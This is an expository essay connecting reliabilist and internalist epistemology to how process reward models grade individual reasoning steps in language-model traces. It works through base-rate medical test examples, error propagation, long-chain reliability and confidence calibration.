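# Reliabilism, Internalism and the Grading of AI Reasoning Steps

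## What it means to grade a reasoning step

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers grade that reasoning, partly to measure how good it is and partly to train further models on the grades. They can grade a final answer with only an answer key, but to grade a single step they need some view of what makes reasoning good. Philosophers have long disputed this question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. They mostly agree that a person can reason well from what she knows and reach a false conclusion, or reason badly and reach a true one. They disagree about what makes her reasoning good. Some say it depends on how often reasoning of that kind reaches the truth, and others say it depends on how well the available reasons support the conclusion.

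A medical test makes a clean example. Take 10,000 people, of whom 1%, or 100, have some disease. The test has a sensitivity of 90% (it comes back positive for 90% of people who are ill) and a specificity of 95% (it comes back negative for 95% of people who are not). So 90 of the 100 ill people test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people 5% test positive too, which is 495. That makes 585 positive results, and only 90 of them, or 15.4%, belong to people with the disease. Bayes' rule gives the same figure by combining the base rate (the share of people who are ill to begin with) with the sensitivity and the rate of false positives:

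$$P(\text{ill}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.01\times 0.90}{0.01\times 0.90+0.99\times 0.05}\approx 0.154$$

Two people now look at the same positive result. Reasoner A works through the rates and infers that the patient is probably not ill. Reasoner B notices that the test catches 90% of cases, ignores how rare the disease is, and infers that the patient is almost certainly ill. Suppose that this patient is one of the 90. Then A has reasoned well and is wrong, and B has reasoned badly and is right. (Strictly, "probably not ill" is a claim about odds, which one ill patient does not refute. Assume that each of them also has to write down a diagnosis, ill or not ill, and that a biopsy later settles the matter.)

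Psychologists call B's mistake base-rate neglect and have studied it in doctors for decades. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* traces the standard test problem to Casscells and colleagues and to Eddy. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* works through a mammogram case with nearly the same numbers, where the chance of cancer after a positive result is about 9%. The mistake is still common. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, and 80% of the physicians got the one on prostate cancer wrong. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the value from Bayes' rule up to rounding, so some of those physicians may have made a smaller error than B's.

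### Four questions about one step

Someone who marks A's and B's inferences could have any of four questions in mind, and for the patient who is in fact ill the marks come out like this:

| Question | A: "not ill" | B: "ill" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the conclusion true? | No | Yes |
| Do the premises support it? | Yes | No |
| Does this kind of inference usually work? | Yes, for 495 of 585 positive results | No, for only 90 of 585 |
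| Does it help to reach the right answer? | No | Yes |

If the patient is instead one of the 495 healthy patients who test positive, the top and bottom rows reverse and the middle two stay the same. A grade based on truth or usefulness therefore depends on which patient was tested, and neither reasoner could know that.

Whether a way of reasoning usually works depends on the setting. Hefter and his co-authors cite figures from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, for a rapid coronavirus test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. When 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus, 2.0% of positive results are correct. When 1,000 in 10,000 carry it, 81.6% are. B's habit of reading "positive" as "ill" would usually be wrong at the lower infection rate and usually right at the higher one, although B ignores the base rate in both cases.

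Truth and usefulness go together in the table, but a step can have one without the other. If A had only repeated that the test has a sensitivity of 90%, the step would have been true but would not have helped reach the diagnosis. Language models regularly produce the opposite case, a faulty step on the way to a right answer.

### Steps, traces and supervision

A *trace* is the whole sequence of steps that a model writes before or with its answer. A *step* is a unit of the trace that draws a conclusion from what came before it. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Developers may cut the text at sentences or blank lines, but Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) warn in their survey of the field, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that this can produce steps of uneven size. A's arithmetic could count as one step or as five, and a single mark for all of it would not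 show where a slip occurred.

*Outcome supervision* means training or grading a model by its final answer alone, while *process supervision* uses the quality of the individual steps. Since people cannot read every trace, developers usually train a second model, a *process reward model*, to score each step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task, grade-school arithmetic problems. A model trained on final answers and a model trained on people's worked solutions had similar error rates (23.5% and 22.3%). Among correct answers, however, 19.8% of the first model's traces contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. Raters often disagreed about which steps were faulty, so the size of this gap is approximate. In 2023,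 Lightman and colleagues had people label model-written steps on much harder competition problems. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), their process-supervised model solved 78% of the test questions, substantially more than outcome supervision achieved.

One of the arithmetic problems shows how a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The model multiplied three by two and got six masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", which makes no sense, but it multiplied by two and correctly answered 12. A solution with a correct final answer and at least one faulty step is a *flawed positive*. Flawed positives are much more common on harder problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% for a set of olympiad-level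 problems.

A step's label does not by itself show which of the four questions the annotator was answering. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to mark the first "major mistake" in each trace. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without first undoing it, so the rule tests for both truth and usefulness. Every step after the first major mistake also got the label "incorrect". Suppose A misreads the base rate as 10% and then correctly calculates a 67% chance of illness from that figure. Under this rule the calculation is labelled incorrect too, although it follows from the misread base rate.

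In grade-school arithmetic such mixing probably does little harm. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, and they expect good processes and good outcomes to coincide less often in other fields.

Later developers have mostly tried to reduce human labour. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs, lists the two main sources of step labels as human annotators and sampled continuations. With sampled continuations, a model completes the trace many times from a given step, and the label depends on how many attempts reach the right answer. *MM-PRM* (2025) calls a step "reliable" if enough of these attempts succeed. Epistemologists, by contrast, call a kind of inference reliable if its conclusions are mostly true across all the occasions on which people make it. The continuations estimate a step's *value*, which is the probability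 that a given model, continuing from that step, reaches the correct final answer. B's step has a high value whenever the patient happens to be ill.

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in use into four categories. Groundedness is whether a step agrees with the facts in the question. Validity is whether it follows from the earlier steps without error. Coherence is whether the earlier steps supply what it needs (a trace that says "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nothing earlier supplies the 42). Utility is whether it contributes to the correct answer. Validity is close to the question about support, and utility is the question about usefulness. No category covers how often a kind of inference works, although reliabilists, a large school of epistemologists, think this is what matters.

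### Where nobody can check the answer

A mathematics grader who doubts the step labels can check the final answer against an answer key. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. But a right answer may show little about the reasoning. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe that a model can get a test question right because it saw the question, or thousands like it, during training. They want evaluators to examine the model's reasoning traces.

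Much of the work that people now want from these systems has no answer key, or has one that arrives late. *BioPRM* (2026) concerns laboratory protocols in biology, where people may discover a bad instruction only after running the experiment. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores the lines of medical notes, and the errors in its example include an invented treatment and a wrong date for a follow-up visit. Those errors are mostly failures to match the record, but a note can match the record perfectly and still contain B's inference.

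Forecasts are even harder to grade. A forecast about next year can't be checked today, and even next year one outcome will be weak evidence of whether the forecast was good, because an event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven. Anyone who graded A by this one patient would conclude that A should have ignored the base rate. A grader needs many cases, or some way to judge the reasoning directly, to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

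*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when a model carries out a task through a series of actions, as an agent does, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. The grade of a step then depends partly on luck again. *PRO-Step* (2026) adds that when a model looks things up as it reasons, a grader has to check both the logic of the step and whether the retrieved passages support it. It also notes that research on process reward models has so far concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic alone can settle whether a step is correct. *FindTheFlaws* treats it as an open question whether the success of process supervision in mathematics will carry over to medicine, law or biology. Reward models now exist for some of these fields, but building one does not settle what its labels should mean.

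### Justification, and what might confer it

A has *justification* and B lacks it. Justification is whatever makes a belief or an inference reasonable to hold or draw, whether or not it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives examples of a justified false belief and an unjustified true one. A physicist of the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments, and whose colleagues all vouched for them, was plausibly justified in believing Newtonian physics, which turned out to be false. Someone who believes that the sky is blue because a horoscope said so has a true belief but no justification for it.

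Most epistemologists now accept fallibilism, the view that a justified belief can be false. The Rebus Community's *Epistemic Justification* supports it with the case of Jane, who believes there is a tree because she seems to see one. A realistic hallucination could give her the same experience, so the experience that justifies her belief cannot guarantee that the belief is true. If fallibilism is right, even a grader with a perfect answer key could not determine the quality of a step from whether its conclusion is true.

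Having good reasons for a claim is also different from holding it because of them. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors who followed the same trial and have the same strong evidence that the defendant is guilty. One believes it because of the evidence, the other because the defendant looks suspicious. Both have justification available to them, which philosophers call propositional justification, but only the first juror's belief is itself justified, which they call doxastic justification. The same can happen in the clinic if a doctor has all the rates on her desk but writes "not ill" because the patient has a healthy colour. She has A's reasons, but her diagnosis lacks what philosophers call the basing relation, because it does not rest on them.

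Turri also argues that resting a belief on good reasons is not enough if the reasoner handles them badly. Suppose two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude from this that the Spurs will win. One uses the ordinary rule that "if p then q" and "p" together yield "q". The other uses his own rule, which lets him derive anything from any two premises. A grader who saw only the premises and the conclusion would have to give both arguments the same mark. For language models, Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace need not represent the reasoning inside the network, and Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to test whether traces are faithful to that reasoning as well as whether they are valid.

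Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Process reliabilism counts a belief as justified if the kind of process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces this view to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. For inferences, the test is conditional reliability, which is how often a kind of inference yields a true conclusion when its premises are true. Internalism holds that justification depends only on what is within the reasoner's mind or accessible to it. Evidentialists, who are usually internalists too, say that a belief is justified if the reasoner's evidence supports it. Other philosophers combine reliability and evidence in a single standard. In practice, the value of a step serves as another standard, though developers adopted it as a cheap source of labels, not as a theory of justification.

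A does well on both reliability and evidence, and B does badly on both, so we can't use the clinic example to choose between reliabilism and internalism. The example does count against grading steps by value, at least when the grader computes value from a single patient's outcome.

No published work seems to apply these theories directly to process reward models, so the connection between the two literatures is an inference. One problem with it is that the theories are about beliefs, and it is far from clear that a language model has any. A grader can avoid this problem by asking how they would grade the written inference if a person had drawn it from the same premises. This works fairly well for judging whether the premises support the conclusion. It works less well for judging reliability, because a model and a person who write the same sentence may have produced it in quite different ways,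 and may make mistakes on quite different occasions.

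## Reliabilism's standard for a good step

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) tried to explain why people count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. He allowed the explanation to use the terms "belief", "truth", "cause" and "frequency", but not terms like "warranted" or "has good grounds", which already contain the idea being explained.

Goldman begins with beliefs that have good logical support but are still unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells one of these cases, in which Arthur justifiably believes q and r, and p follows from them. He also believes p, but only because he would like it to be true. In another version, he starts from q and r but reaches p through confused reasoning that happens to give the right conclusion. In both versions he has the premises for a proof of p, but his belief in p is unjustified. Goldman adds that even knowing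 that the entailment holds would not help if the believer never put these thoughts together.

In a stranger example, Humperdink studies logic with a fraud, who teaches him that any "or" statement with at least 40 parts is very probably true. Humperdink comes across such a statement whose seventh part is "I exist", so the statement is true whenever anyone believes it. He doesn't notice this and believes it because it has 40 parts. A grader who checked only whether his conclusion could be false would give him full marks.

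In both cases, the problem is what caused the belief, so Goldman asked what good causes have in common. His examples of bad causes are confused reasoning, wishful thinking, emotional attachment, guesswork and hasty generalization, and his good ones are ordinary perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection. He proposed that beliefs from the good processes are justified because those processes mostly produce true beliefs, while the bad ones often produce false beliefs. This also explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, because people looking from 30 yards make fewer mistakes. A conclusion from a random sample is better justified than one from a biased sample for the same reason.

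*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) still lists this fit with clear cases among the view's attractions. But an evidentialist can reach the same verdicts on most of these cases by pointing out that guessers and wishful thinkers have no evidence. A more distinctive advantage of reliabilism is that it links justification to truth. If justified beliefs are the ones that come from mostly accurate processes, it is obvious why anyone would want them.

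Goldman did not fix how accurate a process has to be, because he thought the ordinary concept of justification is vague on this point. The process doesn't have to be perfect, but the Stanford Encyclopedia puts the minimum accuracy well above one half.

### Premises and inferences

Goldman uses "process" to mean a general procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. It has to be general because a single event of believing cannot have a success rate, such as being right 80% of the time. Under his base clause, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable procedure that takes no beliefs as input, such as seeing.

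Reasoning needs a different clause, since even perfect reasoning will often produce falsehoods from false premises. This is why Goldman turns to conditional reliability, which for a kind of inference T is

$$R(T)=P(\text{conclusion true}\mid\text{premises true, inference of kind }T)$$

Valid deduction has a conditional reliability of 100%. In the clinic, the conditional reliability of A's inference to "not ill" is 84.6%, and that of B's inference to "ill" is 15.4%. Both inferences start from true statements about the test. Under Goldman's clause for inference, an inferred belief is justified if the inference is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it starts from are themselves justified.

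Neither requirement is enough on its own. Suppose a man reads in his horoscope that it will rain tomorrow, knows that rain would cancel the match, and deduces that there will be no match. His deduction is valid, but he is not justified in believing the conclusion. B has the opposite problem, a bad inference from a chart whose figures are all correct.

Because the premises must be justified too, the clauses apply to the whole history of a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains that this history ends with basic beliefs, such as perceptual ones, which do not rest on other beliefs and so need no further reason. In a written trace, reading the question or a retrieved document plays roughly the part of perception. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), which presents a benchmark for programs that check reasoning, makes a similar distinction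 between whether a source fully backs a factual step and whether the logic of a step is correct.

Goldman also saw that a reliable history may not be enough to justify a belief. In his example, Jones has clear and accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia and that these memories are invented. Jones ignores them and keeps believing what he remembers. His memory is reliable, but he now seems unjustified. Goldman therefore adds that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief if he had used it. By the same condition, a model would be unjustified in keeping its solution to an equation after substituting it back in and finding that it doesn't fit.

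### Errors carried forward

In the earlier case, A misreads the base rate and then correctly calculates a 67% chance of illness. Both steps fail under the annotators' rule. Under Goldman's clauses, the calculation is conditionally reliable, but its conclusion is unjustified if the misreading was careless, and a single label can't record both facts.

Goldman considered a nearly identical case, in which someone starts with a set of beliefs, some of them unjustified, and reasons soundly from them. He grants that this person is justified in a sense, having done as well as could be expected with those beliefs. Goldman calls the view that counts this person as justified *terminal-phase reliabilism*, because it makes justification depend only on the last stretch of reasoning. He sets it aside because knowledge requires a belief's whole history to be sound.

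Graders may want either kind of credit, depending on what the grade is for. A doctor deciding whether to rely on the 67% needs the whole history. A developer who is training a model to reason has more use for the last stretch, because it isolates what the step contributed. If the developer penalizes the calculation, the model may learn to avoid a good method because of a slip somewhere else. (Goldman was not writing about training, and this application is an inference from his distinction.)

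Much current work avoids the question by marking only the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes the task in ProcessBench, a widely used benchmark, as finding the first wrong step or declaring the whole solution correct. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a checker can't do well by calling everything correct.

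Several papers stop there because they see no clear definition of correctness for steps after an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of these individual steps "ill-defined" and therefore labels everything up to a given point as one unit. In an example from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a model drops a pair of parentheses from a logical expression at step 2, then handles the altered expression correctly at steps 5 and 7. The paper treats the ultimate correctness of those two steps as undefined and discards everything after step 2. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), there is no clear definition because a model can get wrong numbers from a correct process or correct numbers from a wrong one.

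But those two possibilities are the same as A and B, and conditional reliability distinguishes them. Steps 5 and 7 are good steps with a bad premise, because they are inferences of a kind that yields truths from truths. Correctness after an error is undefined only if "correct" has to cover both the conclusion and the inference. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does use the word for both, since it counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow.

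Stopping at the first error can also hide a later mistake. In a physics problem from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the trace has 2R, and the later steps use 2R consistently. Step 7 makes a separate mistake, using a wrong displacement that determines the final answer. The annotation rule marks only step 2. A reliabilist would mark steps 2 and 7, and would pass the steps between them that merely use 2R. Graders also disagree about which mistake counts as first. *Cliff* (2026) also uses an AI judge to find the first mistake, but its prompt includes a warning not to be too hard on minor slips that don't affect the answer, so the judge might well stop at step 7.

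First-error marking is still a sensible way to save effort. It requires one decision per trace, and people can agree on that decision more easily than on whether each later step is good. The harm comes from treating later steps as bad without examining them. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents as a strength of its reward model that the reward drops at the first error and stays low for every later step. This helps predict whether the answer will be right, but when the reward is used to grade each step, a sound calculation that follows a misreading also gets a low grade.

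Some annotation schemes distinguish the two. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses "native error" for a step that is itself faulty and "accumulation error" for a valid step with a wrong premise. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, is stricter. If a trace wrongly reports a dog's bark and a later step uses the bark to choose an answer, the later step is marked incorrect and given the same error type as the original mishearing. A later step that only restates the situation can still count as correct.

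These schemes come close to Goldman's inference clause, except that they require correct premises where he requires justified ones. Suppose A read the chart carefully but the hospital had printed the wrong base rate. A's premise and the 67% are then both false but justified. The difference hardly matters in school mathematics, where whatever the problem states is true by stipulation. It matters a good deal in medicine or forecasting, because careful people often start from well-supported premises that turn out to be false.

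To tell a new mistake from an inherited one, a grader also has to find where the error began. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a checker reading from the top may accept the faulty step because it looks plausible, then reject a later step where the consequences show. Their method checks whether each step is supported by the text before it and gives a valid basis for the step after it. Where the two results conflict, the method breaks the passage into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each one, and checks whether the conflict disappears.

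They tried this on 450 medical traces, some with planted errors. With one mid-sized model as the checker, the method found the first error in 40% of faulty traces, compared with 17.8% when the same model judged the whole trace in one reading. It also raised many more false alarms, passing 71.1% of the correct traces while the single reading passed 98.7%. For three of the four models tested, the new method passed fewer correct traces than any of the three alternatives. No combination of model and method found the first error in more than 45% of the faulty traces. In medicine, tools like these would produce quite noisy labels for separating fresh from inherited errors.

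Even a perfect tool of this kind would not apply Goldman's standard. Suppose the biopsy finds disease in A's patient. Anyone tracing the wrong diagnosis to its source would identify A's step, even though it was a good inference with an unlucky result. This problem rarely comes up in mathematics, since valid deduction from true premises never leads to a false conclusion.

### Long chains

Small error rates add up over many steps. If a trace has 20 steps and each has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that none errs is

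$$0.97^{20}\approx 0.54$$

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

Goldman addressed this difficulty in an endnote. Under his clauses, each step passes justification to the next, so the twentieth conclusion would be justified even though the chain behind it is little more reliable than a coin toss. He replied that he was describing the ordinary concept of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that someone who wanted more from the theory could try to strengthen the clauses.

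Graders do want more, and the simplest remedy is to mark the steps and the trace separately, because a trace can consist entirely of good steps and still deserve little trust. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gives each step a verdict of 1 or 0 and multiplies the verdicts, so one bad step fails the whole solution. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* loosely interprets its model's score at each step as the probability that every step so far is right. If such a model's score depended only on the steps' reliability rates, it would fall from 0.97 to 0.54 over 20 equally good steps. Dividing each score by the one before it would recover each step's own rate of 0.97.

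The figure of 54% depends less on independence than it seems to, and more on what the 97% measures. Whatever the connections between steps, the rules of probability give

$$P(\text{no error in }n\text{ steps})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{step }i\text{ right}\mid\text{all earlier steps right})$$

If 97% is the success rate at each position among traces that have been correct so far, the answer is 54% with no further assumption. This rate is close to conditional reliability, which also excludes cases with false premises. But 97% could instead be an average over all steps. Wang and colleagues observe that an error can distort the context for everything after it. If steps after an error go wrong more often, they lower the average, so the success rate on steps with no earlier error must be above 97%.

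Errors may also cluster in certain traces because some problems are harder than others. Suppose the model never errs on half the problems and has a 94% chance of getting each step right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is still 97%, but the share of flawless 20-step traces is now 65%. If a developer knows only that 3% of steps at each position are wrong, the share of flawless traces could be anything from 40%, if no trace has more than one error, to 97%, if the same 3% of traces contain all the errors.

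None of these figures is the chance that the final answer is right, because a model may correct a mistake later, never use the faulty step, or make a second mistake that cancels out the first.

### Steps that state a degree of confidence

So far each step has had a conclusion that is simply true or false. But A would more naturally write "the chance of illness is about 15%" than give a definite diagnosis. Counting true conclusions doesn't work for probability estimates, so reliabilists need another way to measure how well a process does.

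One candidate is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. Suppose B says 90%. If the patient is ill, B scores (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01, far better than A's (0.154 − 1)² = 0.716. But a reliabilist averages the scores over everything the process produces, and over all 585 positive results A averages 0.13 and B averages 0.69.

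According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Jeff Dunn and Weng Hong Tang object to using this average as the measure of justification. Tang's example is a vague silhouette that might be a horse, where the sensible response is a middling confidence, say 0.6. A process that assigns 0.6 and is right 60% of the time averages 0.24, far from the perfect score of 0. It could therefore never count as highly reliable, even though 0.6 is the confidence the evidence supports.

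Dunn prefers calibration. A weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when she says 80%, on 30% of the days when she says 30%, and so on. A process that gives 0.6 to the right silhouettes can be perfectly calibrated, and A is also perfectly calibrated.

In 1986 Goldman objected to calibration with the case of an agent who holds every opinion with a confidence of 0.7, and 70% of whose opinions are true. She is perfectly calibrated, but she may have no good reason for holding many of those opinions at 0.7. Dunn replies that her process should be judged by how it would perform across a range of similar situations, where the match with 70% would disappear if it was a fluke.

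Dunn's reply deals only with luck. A language model might consistently get 70% of its steps right and write "70% confident" after each one. Its calibration would not be accidental, but its confidence would not help a reader decide which steps to doubt. Similarly, in the clinic example, a third reasoner, C, ignores the test and writes "1%" for all 10,000 people. Since 100 of them are ill, C is perfectly calibrated.

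*What is justified credence?*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, makes the same point with an example. Half of the 100 balls in an urn are white. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but considers only its number and sets her confidence that it is white at 0.5. She is well calibrated even though she ignores the color she can see. Tang solves this problem by requiring that confidence match the probability given all the evidence the reasoner has. C fails this requirement because C has the test results and doesn't use them.

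A and C do get different Brier scores. If A also uses the negative results and gives those patients about a 0.1% chance of being ill, A averages 0.0086 over all 10,000 people and C averages 0.0099. The gap is small because most people are healthy and both reasoners rate them as probably healthy.

The M-Phi post proposes a standard that keeps the accuracy score and avoids the objection about the horse. A confidence is justified if no other confidence would have a clearly better expected accuracy, given all the grounds the reasoner has. A's 15.4% passes because, although its average score of 0.13 on positive results is far from perfect, no other single number would do better for those patients. According to the post, this standard picks out the same cases as Tang's and a suitably amended version of Dunn's, with the advantage of explaining why matching the probabilities is worth doing. The Stanford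 Encyclopedia attributes a similar argument for equivalence to Richard Pettigrew, and treats his account and Tang's as mixtures of reliabilism and evidentialism.

A grader should use both measures. Calibration shows whether the steps a model rates at 70% are correct about 70% of the time, and the Brier score also rewards the model for giving high probabilities, such as 95%, to steps that turn out to be correct and low ones, such as 20%, to steps that don't.

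### Marking by the kind of step

Goldman's later work suggests how a reliabilist might grade in practice. Under *approved-list reliabilism*, people first learn from experience which ways of forming beliefs tend to work, and keep something like mental lists of good and bad ones. They then judge a particular belief by checking which list its source is on. Goldman meant this to describe how people ordinarily judge justification, but it is easy to turn into a grading procedure. The grader classifies the step by its kind of inference, looks up or estimates how often that kind succeeds from true premises, and gives the step that rate as its mark. The mark doesn't depend on whether this particular step turns out to be right, so B's step gets 0.15 both before the biopsy and after the biopsy confirms the disease.

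The grader has to get the rate from records, because the text of the step doesn't show it. Beddor stresses that reliability depends on what the world happens to be like, and gives the example of eyesight in a world full of mirages. The reliability of B's habit likewise depended on the infection rate. As far as possible, the grader should use records of the model that wrote the step, not records of people.

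A short record can give a misleading picture of how reliable a process is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, blind from birth, who gains perfect sight through surgery, mistakes a stuffed cat for a live one, and dies of fright. Every belief he formed by sight was false, even though his sight was fine. Similarly, a grader who has seen a kind of step only once, and seen it fail, should not put its success rate at zero.

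The kinds of process must not be too narrow either. Goldman suggests that they should not depend on the content of the beliefs involved. Otherwise "inferring whatever the Pope asserts" would be a perfectly reliable process if the Pope were infallible. Similarly, if "writing 12 in answer to the question about Tyrion's masks" counted as a kind, it would always be right, and a model that had memorized the answer would earn a perfect mark for reasoning. Choosing the right kind is known as the generality problem, and reliabilists have no agreed solution.

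The procedure can give a high score to a wrong step, which most graders will dislike. Suppose a model multiplies single digits correctly 999 times in 1,000, and then writes that 7 × 8 = 54. The step still gets 0.999, because that is how often steps of its kind are correct. A reliabilist could reply that the 54 must have come from a lapse with a poor record of its own, not from the usual multiplication. But if a grader may reclassify a step because it came out wrong, every kind will end up with a perfect record and the rates will be meaningless.

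It seems better to accept the result and report two marks. A calculator can show that 54 is false, and there is no reason to withhold that from the model or its developers. The rate is more useful for steps like A's and B's, which the grader has to mark before anyone knows how the case will turn out.

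## Internalism's standard for a good step

An internalist can grade B's inference in the clinic from the chart alone, whereas a reliabilist needs records of how often such inferences are correct. B ignored the base rate on the chart, so "ill" is a poor conclusion from the evidence B had.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave this idea its best-known form in *Evidentialism* (1985). On their view, an attitude towards a proposition is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. The possible attitudes are believing the proposition, disbelieving it and suspending judgment. A reasoner can therefore go wrong by drawing a conclusion when the evidence doesn't yet favour one. Later evidence doesn't change whether an earlier attitude was justified. The biopsy shows that A's patient is ill, but it doesn't make A's earlier inference a bad one.

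A belief can fit a person's evidence even if they hold it for some other reason, as when Turri's juror goes by the defendant's looks. Conee and Feldman therefore call an attitude "well-founded" only if the person holds it on the basis of evidence that it fits. To rule out selective reading, they also require the attitude to fit every larger body of evidence the person has. B's diagnosis of "ill" fails this condition because it doesn't fit the positive test result and the base rate together, though it may look reasonable to someone who knows only that a test which catches 90% of cases came back positive.

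Their later paper *Internalism Defended* (2001) argues from pairs of people. Two men in an air-conditioned hotel lobby read in yesterday's newspaper that today will be very warm, and both believe it. One of them goes outside and feels the heat, which makes his belief better justified than the other's. In another pair, a teaching assistant in logic and a beginner look at a sentence that both know to be true. The assistant can see that certain other sentences follow from it and the beginner can't, so only the assistant is justified in believing them. In both pairs the difference in justification comes from a difference in the people's minds. Conee and Feldman think this holds generally, so that two people who are exactly alike mentally are justified in the same beliefs, even if a demon is deceiving one of them about everything.

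A reliabilist can also explain the hotel lobby case, since feeling the heat is a better guide to today's weather than an old forecast. The two views give different marks when only the surroundings change. With the coronavirus test, most positive results were wrong where the infection rate was low and right where it was high. If B hasn't been told which rate applies, B has the same evidence in both places and reasons from it in the same way. An evidentialist therefore gives B the same mark in both, while a reliabilist's mark depends on the infection rate.

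Conee and Feldman say little in the 1985 paper about what makes an attitude fit a body of evidence. A grader has to supply that account, which is most of the work of grading a step.

Laurence BonJour asks for more than evidence. In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), he describes Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it, or that anyone could. One day it gives him the true belief that the President is in New York. BonJour considers this belief irrational because, as far as Norman can tell, it came from nowhere. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), he generalizes this requirement. If some feature of a belief makes it likely to be true, the believer needs access to good reasons for thinking that the belief has this feature and that beliefs with it are likely to be true. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation,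 and reasoning*, lists him among the philosophers who hold that knowledge must pass some test of reflection.

For a written trace, having evidence and having access to it are mostly the same, because both the model and the grader can read the question and the earlier steps. Facts that the model absorbed in training are the exception. If the model writes that a test has a specificity of 95% and nothing in the trace supports the figure, then under BonJour's requirement the grader has a reason to ask where it came from, no matter how well the model remembers such figures.

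### Seeing that the premises support the conclusion

Richard Fumerton makes a similar demand of inference. In *Metaepistemology and Skepticism* (1995), he argues that to be justified in believing P on the basis of E, a person must be justified in believing both E and that E makes P probable. One of his examples is a palm reader who infers from a short line on Fred's hand that he will die soon. She may be right that the line is short, but she has no reason to think that lines on a palm have anything to do with length of life.

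Paul Boghossian's *What Is Inference?* (2014) includes a related demand in its definition of inference. Under its *taking condition*, a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. Boghossian contrasts this with a depressive who can't think "I am having so much fun" without going on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the depressive hasn't inferred the second from the first.

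The taking can be mistaken. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) compare a mistaken taking to seeing a straight stick as bent, which is still seeing. So B does make an inference, but a bad one.

Lewis Carroll had found a difficulty with demands of this kind long before, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
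- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise says he doesn't yet accept that Z follows, so Achilles writes a further premise (C) in his notebook, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise gladly accepts C, but he still doesn't see that Z follows from A, B and C, so Achilles needs another premise (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles keeps adding premises in this way, and they never reach Z.

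If seeing the connection between premises and conclusion means holding one more belief and reasoning from it, every inference requires another inference. This regress is a problem for both Fumerton's principle and a grader who wants each step to include an explanation of why it follows.

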